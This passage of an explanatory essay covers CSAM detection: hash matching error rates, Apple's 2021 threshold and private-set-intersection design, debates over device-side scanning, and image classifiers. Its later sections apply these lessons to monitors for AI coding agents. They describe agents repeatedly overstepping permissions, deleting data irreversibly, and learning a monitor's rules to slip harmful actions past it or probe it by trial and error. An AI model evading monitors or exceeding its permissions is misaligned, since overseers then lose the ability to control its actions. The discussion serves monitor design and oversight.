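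According to LinkedIn data reported by the European Commission, the company processed 8 million images and videos from the EU in about five and a half months of 2021. Reviewers checked 75 files as potential CSAM and confirmed 31, of which only 6 were already known. The other 44, or 59%, were false alarms. Even if hash matching had caused all 44, it would have wrongly flagged only about one item in 180,000.

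That is much better than the Leuven estimate for PhotoDNA with a million entries, which was one false match per 20,000 faces. At that rate, LinkedIn would have had about 400 false matches. The company may have used a shorter list or a stricter threshold, and not all its images were faces. Still, the difference is a reason not to apply the rates for celebrity portraits directly to all of a service's traffic.

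Microsoft told the European Commission that it did not have enough data to calculate an error rate for PhotoDNA, even though it reported processing 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identifying just over 26,000 as CSAM.

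## Apple's rule of thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known CSAM as they uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Apple expected NeuralHash to make mistakes, so it designed the system so that it could not see any of an account's matching pictures until the account reached a threshold of 30 matches. Apple withdrew the plan after objections over privacy and security, so nobody knows how it would have performed on customers' photographs. It did publish the numbers behind its threshold, which outsiders can check.

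### From a photograph to a report

Apple (2021) describes the sequence in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. The phone computes a photograph's NeuralHash code and compares it with an encrypted list of codes stored in the operating system. The comparison is blinded, meaning that the phone performs it but cannot read the result. The phone then uploads the photograph with a safety voucher, an encrypted package containing the result and a small copy of the photograph.

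Once an account passes the threshold, Apple's servers can open only the vouchers of the matching photographs. A second perceptual hash, which runs only on the servers, then checks the small copies against the known material. If it confirms the matches, human reviewers look at the copies. If they see CSAM, they disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the user can appeal.

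Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, explain how a phone can compare a code with a list it cannot read. The method uses points on an elliptic curve, which software can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the multiplier. Apple chooses a secret number α. It converts each listed code *x* to a point H(*x*) and stores αH(*x*) in a table on the phone, along with αG, where G is a fixed public point. For a photograph with code *y*, the phone looks up the entry P in the place where *y* would be, draws two random numbers β and γ, and computes:

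Q = βH(*y*) + γG

S = βP + γ(αG)

The phone encrypts the voucher with a key made from S and sends Q with it. If *y* is on the list, P equals αH(*y*), so S equals αQ, and Apple can compute the key because it knows α. If *y* is not on the list, S is a random point that Apple cannot compute. The phone doesn't know α, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

Some of the listed codes did not fit in the table, so the phone would miss the corresponding pictures. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021), a post on the cryptography blog Decentralized Thoughts, considers this acceptable because Apple wanted to find people with many known images.

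### How thirty shares make a key

A match opens only the outer layer of a voucher. The small copy is inside a second layer, which the phone encrypts with one secret key for the whole account. Opening the outer layer also reveals a share of that key. This technique is called threshold secret sharing. In Apple's example, software splits a secret into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten. Any ten shares are enough to reconstruct the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it.

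With a threshold of two, the technique needs only a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The phone picks a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, with each step to the right. Each share is a point on this line, such as height 10 after one step or height 13 after two. Anyone with two points can draw the line and trace it back to 7. A line from any starting height could pass through a single point, so with only one share, the secret could be anything. A threshold of three needs a parabola, and a threshold of 30 needs a curve whose equation has 30 coefficients.

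Apple could still have learned that a user had, say, 12 matches by counting how many outer layers opened. To prevent this, phones would sometimes replace a real voucher with a synthetic one that opened like a match but contained only noise. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts, 95 of a user's vouchers open, 25 of them real matches and 70 synthetic. With a threshold of 30, the server has too few real shares to recover the key, and it cannot tell which vouchers are real. Once there are enough real shares, a decoding algorithm can separate them from the noise.

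### Where the number comes from

Apple's tests of NeuralHash found three false matches in 100 million photographs and none in about 500,000 images of adult pornography. To be cautious, Apple then assumed a false match rate of one in a million photographs. It chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion, even if the account held more photographs than the largest existing library. Apple described its safety margin as two orders of magnitude, but one in a million is only about 33 times the rate measured in the first test.

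Apple did not publish the library size it assumed. Rescorla remarked in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that the other figures were enough to work it out, but he left the sum to others. If a library holds *N* photographs and each has a chance *p* of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = *Np*. If the errors are independent and *p* is small, the number of false matches closely follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least 30 is then:

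P(30 or more) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!, summed over *k* = 30, 31, 32, …

With 5.77 million photographs and a rate of one in a million, λ is 5.77. The chance of exactly 30 false matches is 0.80 trillionths, the chance of 31 is 0.15 trillionths, the chance of 32 is 0.03 trillionths, and all higher counts together add 0.01 trillionths. The total is 0.99 trillionths, just inside Apple's target, so a threshold of 30 is enough for libraries of up to roughly 5.8 million photographs.

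If Apple chose the smallest threshold that met its target, it must have assumed a library of between 5.4 and 5.8 million photographs. An account may need 31 matches rather than 30, because in the protocol that Bhowmick and colleagues describe, the vouchers open only when the matches exceed the threshold. In that case, the upper limit rises to about 6.2 million photographs.

The next table shows how much requiring a minimum number of matches can reduce false alarms when errors are independent. It uses the same library of 5.77 million photographs, which would contain nearly six false matches on average.

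| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 6.9% |
| 20 | 3 in a million |
| 30 | 1 in a trillion |

Most people have far fewer photographs. For a library of 50,000, a threshold of seven would meet the same target. Apple needed 30 because it applied one threshold to everyone, including the owner of the largest library.

The high threshold also protects people who have abuse images but stay below it. Forsyth (2021), in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, assessed the system at an early stage from material Apple showed him. He called the rate of missed images "moderate" but thought the system was nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many known pictures. The arithmetic supports this if misses are independent. Even if NeuralHash recognised only half of the listed pictures, someone with 100 of them would almost certainly reach 30 matches,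 though someone with 40 would have only about a one in 900 chance of doing so.

### When false matches come together

The calculation assumes that one false match in a library does not make another more likely. This is doubtful because people take thousands of pictures of the same children, pets and places, so a library is not a random sample of the world's photographs.

Apple's test used 100 million photographs, which is plenty for estimating an average rate of false matches. If the true rate were one in a million, Apple should have found about 100 false matches, and it found three. *Revisiting First Impressions*, an article from the privacy research organisation Open Privacy, nevertheless criticises the test as too small, noting that WhatsApp users were already sharing 4.5 billion photographs a day in 2017. The article's stronger objections are that Apple did not describe the photographs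 or give the length of the list, and that a low average can hide a very high error rate for one kind of photograph.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate a false-match rate of 0.06% for faces against a list of a million, which is 600 times the rate Apple assumed. At that rate, a library of 50,000 photographs of faces would have 50,000 × 0.0006 = 30 expected false matches and a slightly better than even chance of reaching the threshold. A library of about 9,600 such photographs would already exceed Apple's target of one in a trillion.

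This is an illustration, not a forecast for parents with many photos on their phones, because the 0.06% rate comes from celebrity portraits. At that rate, Apple's test on 500,000 pornographic images would have produced about 300 false matches, but it produced none. The test was nevertheless too small to confirm Apple's assumption for such images. If the true rate were six in a million, a test of that size would still find no false matches about one time in twenty.

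Photographs taken in quick succession cause a more direct problem, because one false match can lead to several. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a round-up of reactions to the plan, quotes Sarah Jamie Lewis, who pointed out that Apple's system removed duplicates but that the frames of a burst are different photographs of the same subject. If one frame falsely matches, the frames next to it may well get the same code and match too, and the protocol can count each of them.

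As an extreme case, suppose someone takes 50,000 photographs in bursts of ten, and the frames in each burst either all match or all fail to match. Three falsely matching bursts out of 5,000 would then be enough to reach the threshold of 30 matches. If each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching, the chance that at least three do is about one in 48 million, roughly 20,000 times Apple's limit.

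Apple said it might adjust the threshold as it learned more about NeuralHash's error rate, while keeping to the one-in-a-trillion target. It could have learned little about that rate from customers' own photographs, because the encryption that protected accounts below the threshold also prevented Apple from seeing or counting their false matches.

### The second hash and the reviewers

If an innocent account reached 30 matches, Apple would still have checked the pictures with a second hash and then by manual review before reporting anyone. Rescorla argued that the second hash would stop deliberately altered pictures only if Apple kept the function secret, because otherwise an attacker might produce a picture that matched under both hashes. Because the second hash ran on servers, Apple could also replace it without updating phones. The security writer Bruce Schneier, also quoted in *NeuralHash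 Implementation and Collision*, doubted that the second hash was part of the original design. *Expanded Protections for Children* does not mention it and goes straight from the threshold to manual review.

For unaltered photographs, the Leuven results support Rescorla's worry that Apple's two hashes might make the same mistakes. NeuralHash and PhotoDNA may not confuse the same pairs, but both did worse on faces, so functions that different companies built in very different ways can evidently share a weakness. Apple did not publish its second function, so nobody outside the company could test how often it made the same mistake as NeuralHash.

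Human review is probably the stronger safeguard against false matches between faces. Apple did not have the listed images, so its reviewers would not have compared a picture with its supposed match. They would only have had to decide whether the small copy showed CSAM, and thirty ordinary portraits of a grandchild plainly do not. A family photograph of a child in the bath would be harder to judge at low resolution. Even if the reviewers decided correctly, strangers would have looked at an innocent person's private pictures, which the threshold was supposed to make extremely rare.

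### A count of two or three

In 2024, Belgium, which then held the EU Council presidency, proposed much lower thresholds in a draft law on CSAM. According to *Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic* (2024) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, services would report a user after two hits for known images, or three for new images and attempts to solicit children. EDRi objected that the calculation behind the rule assumed that a person uploads only once, although people post continually.

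The objection is sound. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000, and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless pictures has a 26% chance of at least two false hits and an 8% chance of at least three. After 5,000 pictures, the chance of at least three is 88%. A count that never resets will eventually flag almost everyone who keeps sending pictures. Apple avoided this mistake by calculating its threshold for a whole photo library, which it assumed was larger than any that existed.

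CDT Europe's *Feedback on the Belgian Presidency's compromise* (2024) describes a revised proposal for new images, which required two automated flags or one user report, with a human check of pseudonymised material. The Council dropped mandatory scanning in autumn 2025 and moved towards voluntary detection, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

### Counting an agent's alarms

Developers can also count alarms about AI agents. Claude Code, for example, has a limit on repeated blocks. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, and a session contains 40 calls. Stopping the agent at the first alarm would interrupt about a third of harmless sessions. Waiting for five alarms would interrupt only about one in 20,000, if the errors were independent. This rule would still catch an agent that repeatedly oversteps its permissions in small ways. If the agent made 40 harmful calls,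 a monitor that detects only half of such calls would almost always raise at least five alarms.

But an agent tends to reuse methods it has found, and a monitor that misjudges a command will probably misjudge it again. The same 1% error rate could come entirely from one session in 100, in which the agent issues a harmless command 40 times and the monitor flags it every time. Waiting for five alarms would then interrupt one harmless session in 100, which is 200 times the rate for independent errors. Waiting for 30 would interrupt just as many. Adding up alarms across sessions doesn't remove the problem either, because copies of the same model are likely to behave in similar ways.

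A developer could count repeated alarms about the same command as one, much as Apple removed duplicate photographs. This would stop a repeated harmless command from bringing the count to the threshold by itself, but would do the same for a harmful one. A second monitor might help more if it rarely makes the same mistakes as the first.

Waiting for several matches is also riskier with agents than it was for Apple. A listed picture stays in the library while matches accumulate, and Bhowmick and colleagues suggest that the server might look for accounts over the threshold only once a week. An agent can delete the only copy of a folder in a single call, before a rule that requires five alarms would take effect. The monitor therefore has to block actions that nobody can undo on the first alarm, even though this means more false alarms. After a wrongly blocked command, the developer usually has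 to answer a question or try again, which is much easier to put right than a mistaken report to the police.

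## Who controls the list and what the scan reveals

Requiring 30 matches would have protected Apple's customers from accidental errors, but not from someone putting the wrong pictures on the list. That danger is central to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson et al., October 2021; revised for a journal in 2024). The paper criticises device-side scanning in general, meaning any check of content on a person's own device before an app encrypts or uploads it. Ross Anderson, who co-wrote it, thought Apple's design was "probably about the best that could be done" but still did not consider it trustworthy.

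Governments want device-side scanning because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message, so the company that carries it can't match its pictures on a server. According to the IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025), reports of CSAM fell by about 40%, or 6.9 million, in one year after Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023. Susan Landau, who also co-wrote the Abelson paper, summarises supporters' argument that people without abuse images have nothing to fear from device-side scanning, because no information about them ever leaves their phones.

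### Adding other pictures to the list

Matching software works equally well on any picture. If someone adds the codes of protest photographs to the list, a scanner built for CSAM will find those too. Abelson and colleagues argue that only a policy decision prevents this. They add that a scanner on a company's servers can check only what people upload, whereas one on a phone could, after a small change, search everything on the device.

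One precedent is Green Dam, software that China required on all PCs sold in the country from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Its bugs let any website a user visited take control of the PC.

Apple's answer to this objection was that it would accept a code only if at least two child safety organisations, working under different governments, had each supplied it. Its reviewers would also have to confirm that the matching pictures showed CSAM. A government that got a political photograph onto the list would therefore gain nothing unless it also coerced the reviewers, and Apple promised to refuse any such request.

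This rule would have been a good defence against one corrupt organisation or one government acting in secret, but a weaker one against open pressure on Apple, which could change the rule. Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control and removed a Russian opposition voting app from its Russian store. They also ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list.

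*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) defends device-side scanning. Levy and Robinson were both technical directors in British intelligence and cybersecurity, though they were not stating government policy. They accept that a government might coerce the people who keep the list, and they advise assuming that at least one of those people has a sexual interest in children. Their main safeguard is to have people check a flagged picture, first a moderator at the company, then NCMEC, then the national police. Even if NCMEC had tampered with the list, the company's moderator would see that the picture was not CSAM.

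That safeguard depends on the company being independent of whoever corrupted the list, and on someone reviewing the match before the company reports it. Levy and Robinson concede that a few companies skip the first check. In 2025, Amazon filed about 1.1 million reports to NCMEC about material from the public web that it had scanned before training AI models. Human review then found that 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. The scanned material was not people's private photographs, but the case shows that a report can reach a clearinghouse before anyone has confirmed it.

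### Checking what the codes stand for

Few organisations may lawfully hold abuse images, so almost nobody else can check what images a list of hashes represents, and Apple couldn't either. Abelson and colleagues conclude that the secrecy such a system needs is incompatible with accountability.

Apple proposed to publish a root hash, a short code computed from the whole encrypted list, with every version of its operating system. Users could have compared it with the root hash on their own phones to check whether Apple had given them a different list. An auditor could also have confirmed, in a secure room, that Apple had included only codes that the organisations had in common. But the organisations would not have had to show the auditor any pictures, so the audit would not have proved that the codes stood for CSAM.

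Levy and Robinson propose closing this gap by letting a third party inspect the pictures. They would also tie each query to the published root hash, so that matching fails if someone has changed the list. They acknowledged that the law did not yet allow such an inspection and that the child protection organisations had not agreed on a single list, but expected both problems to be fairly easy to solve.

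NCMEC has since shown that outsiders can inspect a list. In July 2023 it hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large firms, to audit the 538,922 images and videos on its hash list. Moderators reviewed the items twice over three months. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* reports that they assessed 99.99% as verified CSAM, which leaves about 50 items in doubt. The moderators used NCMEC's review system but made their own judgements.

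The audit is good evidence that nobody had used that list for other purposes by 2023. Auditors have to repeat it as the list grows, and it cannot show that a given phone uses the audited list. They may also have to test the codes as well as look at the pictures, because Abelson and colleagues warn that an attacker could alter a genuine abuse image so that its code also matches an unrelated picture. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, look for ways to let the public verify systems that keep both the list and the users' pictures private.

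Secrecy also makes it hard to check error rates. Levy and Robinson write that they know of large-scale private tests in which PhotoDNA had a false positive rate of around one in 50 billion and recognised more than 99% of copies after ordinary changes. The figure that the European Commission took from Farid may therefore come from a test. But Levy and Robinson, like Farid, don't describe the test conditions, so nobody can compare the result with the Leuven study's much higher rates.

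### Giving people the detector

A company that scans on its own servers can keep its detector secret. If the detector runs on phones, the phones' owners can reverse-engineer it and test images against it. Researchers have shown that people can evade both perceptual hashes and learned classifiers, and Abelson and colleagues expect evasion to be easier when people have the detector on their own devices.

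Levy and Robinson agree that offenders can tamper with an app, but say the damage depends on whose phone it is. Offenders who exchange pictures with one another have every reason to disable a scanner, unlike a child who receives abuse images from an adult. This is a good argument for software that warns potential victims, but it gives little support to Apple's plan to search for collections of such images in the owner's own photo library.

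Storing a list on people's phones may also endanger the children in the pictures. Farid wrote that nobody should be able to reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA code, but Abelson and colleagues cite Neal Krawetz, who recovered a grey thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels, sometimes enough to identify a person. They consider NeuralHash much less vulnerable because its codes are shorter, and Apple also encrypted its list of NeuralHash codes.

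Another option is to keep the list on a server and have the phone send a query. This protects the list better, but the query can reveal something about the user's picture. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) uses private set intersection, the family of methods that includes Apple's protocol. It rejects the common shortcut of sending only the first part of a code because even that leaks some information.

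### Searching everyone

A scanner on every phone searches people whom nobody suspects, without the reason police normally need for a search. Abelson and colleagues call this bulk surveillance and note that the expense of searching has protected citizens in the past. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, but once every phone has a scanner, searching one more phone costs almost nothing.

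Levy and Robinson reply that antivirus and fraud detection software already inspects people's data on their own devices and sometimes incriminates them. They also cite a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, in which more than 75% said detecting child sexual abuse was at least as important as personal privacy. The survey shows support for detection, but not for any particular way of doing it. The comparison with antivirus software is also weak, because people install that software to protect themselves, whereas a scanner for child sexual abuse material may report the device's owner to the police.

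The benefits are hard to measure. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 to local forces. That year, police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse, and the authorities safeguarded over 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson say they can't tell how many of these cases depended on a report.

Better software would not resolve this dispute, because even a matcher that made no mistakes would search everyone, and some people think the police need grounds for suspicion before searching anyone.

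### Why Apple gave up

Apple paused its plan in September 2021 "to collect input and make improvements", according to IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout*. It dropped the plan in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data", as quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*.

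Apple (2023) gave fuller reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for the plan's return. Apple said that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves. It also argued that a tool for one kind of content could lead to demands for others, and that users could not be sure whether anyone had redirected it towards political or religious material. The letter also mentioned innocent people on other platforms who had got into trouble for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

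In 2021, Apple said that its two-government rule, published root hash and outside audits would settle the question of misuse. By 2023 it had largely accepted its critics' view that they would not, though the letter doesn't describe any new technical discovery. The argument about babies is less relevant to the plan, because a parent's new photograph isn't on any list and a matcher could flag it only through a collision. Those cases probably involved classifiers, which Apple had not proposed to use for reporting anyone.

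Apple did keep a classifier, however. Its Communication Safety feature warns children when they receive or try to send pictures containing nudity, and by 2023 it was on by default for all child accounts. Apple considers this compatible with privacy because the software runs on the device and Apple never gets access to the pictures.

### What a monitor reads and what it reveals

Apple's choice makes sense only if we distinguish reading a picture from revealing it. Matchers and classifiers both have to process unencrypted content, including harmless pictures. They differ in what someone else can learn from the result, which also depends on where the result is sent.

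| Design | What the software reads | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on a company's servers | Every upload | The matching picture, to the company |
| Apple's 2021 plan | Every photograph on its way to iCloud Photos | Small copies of matching pictures, to Apple, once an account passes the threshold |
| The IWF's upload prevention | Every file that a user tries to send | That the app has blocked a file, to the sender |
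| Apple's nudity warnings, as of 2021 | Every picture a child sends or receives in Messages | A warning to the child and, for some under 13, a notice to the parents |

A hash match can reveal only that a listed picture, or one with a similar code, is present. Even a government that controlled the list could find only people with copies of pictures it already knew about. A photograph that only its owner has seen would stay private unless it matched by accident. A classifier can flag pictures that are not on any list. One trained to recognise protest banners, for example, could flag a picture that the phone's owner took an hour ago.

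The IWF wants encrypted services to use a form of matching that reveals even less than Apple's plan. Before encrypting a file, the app would compare its hash with the list and refuse to send the file if it matched. The app would report nothing to the company or the police. At least two people at the IWF review each picture before adding it to the list, and the picture must be criminal under UK law. The IWF compares this matching with the malware checks that people already accept. In *Separating fact from fiction on the technology*, Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, stresses that hash matching has long been used to find malware.

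Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said in a statement about the proposed EU law on CSAM that the technology for known images "works, is in use today, is privacy protecting" (IWF, 2025). The record of *Image Intercept*, the IWF's matching service for smaller companies, is evidence that the technology finds known images. In 2025 the service compared 12.6 million files with the list and produced 16,339 confirmed matches, about one in 770. These figures don't include missed copies or false matches, and they don't show how well blocking would work inside an encrypted app.

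Smith's claim about privacy is right about what this design reveals. If the app only blocks files, no stranger sees a picture that matched by mistake, and nobody can use the list to identify dissidents. A government could still use the list to stop people from sending a picture. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis applies no matter who receives the alert, explicitly including software that notifies only the user. EuroISPA (2026), an association of internet providers, likewise opposes any measure in the EU law that would circumvent encryption, including measures that act before a message is sent.

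Revealing less also makes the system less useful to the police. Child Safety in Europe's *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025) accepts that designs which only block or warn protect privacy better but limit prosecutions and the safeguarding of victims. Farid hoped that one listed picture would lead the police to a whole collection, but this requires somebody to receive a report. Without reports or reviewers, measuring how many blocked files were harmless would also be very hard.

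### Which objections apply to AI monitors

People who use a coding agent also depend on rules that someone else chose. Criminal law defines CSAM and clearinghouses vet the list entries, but misbehaviour by an agent has no such settled definition. In Claude Code, Anthropic supplies a classifier and customers can add their own rules. The developer with the `old_runs` folder wants a monitor that keeps the agent to her instructions. Her employer might also want to know whether she is copying code to a private account, and the AI company whether she is writing malware. One monitor could serve all three purposes, and she might know only about the first.

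The worry about extending the list is therefore at least as serious here, especially for classifiers. To add something new to a hash matcher's list, someone has to supply the pictures. If the monitor is a language model that follows written instructions, adding one sentence to them may be enough. A model that can judge whether the developer wanted a folder deleted can also judge whether she is unhappy in her job, if she has mentioned it to the agent.

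Outsiders can inspect fixed rules for agents much more easily than a list of abuse images, because it is legal to possess the text of a dangerous command and publishing it exposes no victim. A company can also publish the instructions it gives a classifier, but nobody can reliably predict from these how the model will judge a particular command, so auditors need to test it. If the company published a hash of the rules and the model, as Apple planned to do for its list, customers could tell that something had changed since the last audit, but not how the new version behaves.

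Publishing a detector is risky because the monitored model might encounter the rules in its training data or while it is working, and then choose harmful actions that the monitor lets through. Developers can run the monitor on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, whereas Apple had to put its matcher on the phones of the people it was checking. An agent that gets a message after every blocked action may still discover by trial and error what the monitor allows. Abelson and colleagues describe defending models that run on a server by watching the queries and cutting off anyone who seems to be probing. A limit on repeated blocks, such as Claude Code's, can do something similar.

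NCMEC's audit is an example of one possible compromise between secrecy and full publication. Outside moderators saw the material, and NCMEC published the result but kept the list private. An AI company could give auditors access to its monitor, let them choose the test cases, and publish the error rates they find. Customers would still have to trust the auditors, but would not have to rely on the company's word alone.

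The objection to searching without suspicion does not apply to the agent itself. People have a recognised claim to privacy against companies and the state, but there is no agreement that an agent has one against those who run it. A developer can check every tool call without first having grounds to suspect the agent, and it helps that each check takes little computation.

The agent's user has a claim to privacy, but a monitor often has to read her messages to determine what she authorised. Those messages may contain unpublished results, a client's name or details of her health. If the model runs on the AI company's servers, the company already receives the conversation, so an automatic check there need not give anyone new access to it. Storing the flagged session, showing it to staff or sending it to her employer would give new access. An alarm about the agent's mistake could then expose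 private information about a user who had done nothing wrong.

A monitor that only blocks the deletion of `old_runs` and tells the agent to ask first doesn't need to report anything to anyone else. If a person reviews the alarm, they need to see the developer's request as well as the command, but rarely the whole conversation. The monitor could show them only the blocked command and the relevant messages, much as Apple's reviewers would have seen only the matching pictures.

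## Classifiers for images that no list contains

A photograph that an abuser has just taken is not on any list, so a service needs a classifier to catch it. Technology companies told Farid in 2008 that building one was too hard, but Google had one by 2018.

### From labelled pictures to a score

Training starts with a large set of pictures that people have labelled as abuse or not abuse. A neural network takes in one picture at a time and outputs a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are arbitrary. After each score, software compares it with the label and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, so that scores for abuse images rise and scores for harmless ones fall. When the scores stop improving, the developers test the network on labelled pictures it has never processed.

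The harmless examples matter as much as the abuse images. If they were mostly landscapes and office parties, the network could classify nearly every training picture correctly by detecting bare skin, and it would then flag many ordinary beach photographs. The developers need to include adult pornography, swimming lessons and toddlers in the bath among the harmless pictures, so that bare skin alone no longer distinguishes the two groups.

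These classifiers also need real abuse images for training. Thorn, an American non-profit, trained its classifier partly on material reported to NCMEC, as Ashley Belanger wrote in Ars Technica in November 2024. Thorn's product Safer matches uploads against hash lists and can also run the classifier on whatever doesn't match. Belanger was reporting on a joint release with Hive, a moderation software company, that made the classifier available to Hive's customers as well. The software returns a risk score, and a person at the customer's company is supposed to decide what to do about it.

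A score of 0.9 means that the network rated the picture as more like the abuse images in its training set than a picture that scored 0.8. It does not mean that the picture has a 90% chance of being CSAM. Developers can rescale the scores to work as probabilities on a test set, but those probabilities will be wrong on a service where abuse images are much rarer than in the test set.

Whoever runs the classifier therefore has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the software flags a picture. The cut-off works like the distance threshold of a perceptual hash. Suppose a service tests three cut-offs on 1,000 abuse images and 100,000 harmless ones. The results below are invented for illustration.

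| Cut-off | Abuse images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 4,000 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 300 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 10 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 290 false alarms but misses 300 more abuse images. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after an image is flagged. A service whose reviewers check each flagged image before anyone else is told can use a lower cut-off than one that closes accounts automatically, if it has enough reviewers. Some services might use a higher cut-off for blocking an upload until someone has checked it and a lower one for adding it to a review queue.

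### New pictures and generated ones

The case for classifiers depends on *r*, the share of harmful items that repeat an entry on the list. Image generators lower *r* because one person can use them to produce thousands of new abuse images, including images of real children made from ordinary photographs. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before.

Classifiers also find new pictures for reviewers to confirm and add to the lists. Matching can then catch copies of those pictures with much less computation and fewer mistakes than a classifier. Without classifiers, new material reaches the lists only when a user reports it, the police seize it or an analyst comes across it.

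### How often the classifiers are wrong

The best-known error rates for Thorn's classifier come from Thorn. The European Commission repeated them in its 2022 impact assessment for a proposed law on CSAM. According to these figures, when the classifier is set so that 99.9% of what it flags is CSAM, it finds 80% of the CSAM in the test set.

Those two numbers are precision and recall, which don't determine the false positive rate. The classifier wrongly flagged about 8 in every 10,000 harmless pictures if half the test pictures were CSAM, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 if only a tenth were. It is also unclear from the figures whether the harmless pictures were hard to classify, such as family photographs of naked toddlers, or easy. Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, told Belanger that platforms would not be interested in a tool whose alarms were nearly all wrong, but he gave no error rates.

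No independent public test of Thorn's or Google's classifier on real abuse images seems to exist, in large part because a university could not legally keep the test images. Researchers working with the police have sometimes tested their own systems. Macedo, Costa and dos Santos (2018), in *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection*, combined a pornography detector with age-estimation software and tested it on a collection assembled with Brazil's federal police. It classified about 80% of the images correctly. Image models have improved greatly since then, so the result doesn't indicate how well Thorn's software performs today. The study does help explain why the problem is hard, since a system has to get two quite different judgements right, one about age and one about sexual content.

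Figures from live services are not much more help, because neither Meta nor Google reports classifiers' results separately. LinkedIn's 2021 figures cover few files but are more informative. Reviewers checked 75 flagged files and confirmed 31 as abuse material, 6 of which were already known. If hash matching flagged only those 6, other methods flagged the remaining 69, of which reviewers confirmed 25, or 36%. On that assumption, nearly two in three flags for new material were wrong, but hash matching alone would have missed 25 of the 31 abuse files, so both sides of the European argument could cite these figures.

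A much higher figure, 48%, often comes up in that argument. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposed law, cites it in *‘Danger to Democracy’* as an error rate that Germany's federal criminal police reported for 2024. The figure is the share of incoming reports that the police found not to be criminal under German law. It includes reports that began with hash matching or a user's complaint, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier errs.

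### A father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. His wife called their health care provider, and a nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to look at before a video consultation. The father, whom Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* calls Mark, took the pictures on his Android phone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

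Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account for "harmful content", and he lost his email, his contacts, years of photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google turned him down.

Google had also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation. An investigator used search warrants to obtain his searches, location history, messages and stored files, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report and asked again for his account. Google still refused, and it stood by its decision when Hill published the story in August 2022. Hill also found a father in Houston who had photographed his son for a doctor, lost his Google account and been cleared by the police.

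Mark had just taken the pictures, so no hash list could have contained them. Hill reports that Google's classifier flagged them and that a human moderator would then have reviewed them. Google told her that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and had later found another problem in his account, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video, but thought it was probably a private family moment from one morning.

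The classifier may have been right about everything visible in the picture. Many abuse images also show a close-up of a child's genitals. This picture was harmless because a nurse had asked for it and a doctor was going to look at it, but the image showed neither fact. A more accurate image model would have had the same difficulty. The reviewers had it too, although they could easily have dismissed a false match between ordinary portraits.

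Context could have shown that the pictures were meant for a doctor, but Google had little of it because Mark's wife had sent them through the health care provider's own messaging system. The police got that context by going through almost everything Mark had stored online. A service that wanted its classifier to make fewer such mistakes would have to give it access to more of people's private messages.

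Monitors for coding agents have an advantage here, because the developer's request is usually in the same conversation as the command, and she is at her keyboard to answer a question. Google could also have asked Mark for an explanation. His appeal in effect gave one, but Google either didn't believe him or didn't think his explanation was enough. When a judgement depends on context, somebody has to be able to hear the explanation and change the result.

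### Known material, new material and grooming

The difference between a list and a classifier now matters in European Union law. EU privacy rules for electronic communications normally stop messaging companies from searching their users' private messages. Since 2021, a temporary exception has let companies search for CSAM voluntarily. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do. The EU has been negotiating a permanent law, which its opponents call Chat Control, since the Commission proposed one in 2022.

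*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) sets out three things that the permanent law might let companies look for.

| Scope | What companies may look for | Method it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known material | Images that somebody has already confirmed as CSAM | Matching against a list |
| New material | Abuse images that are not in any database | A classifier for images |
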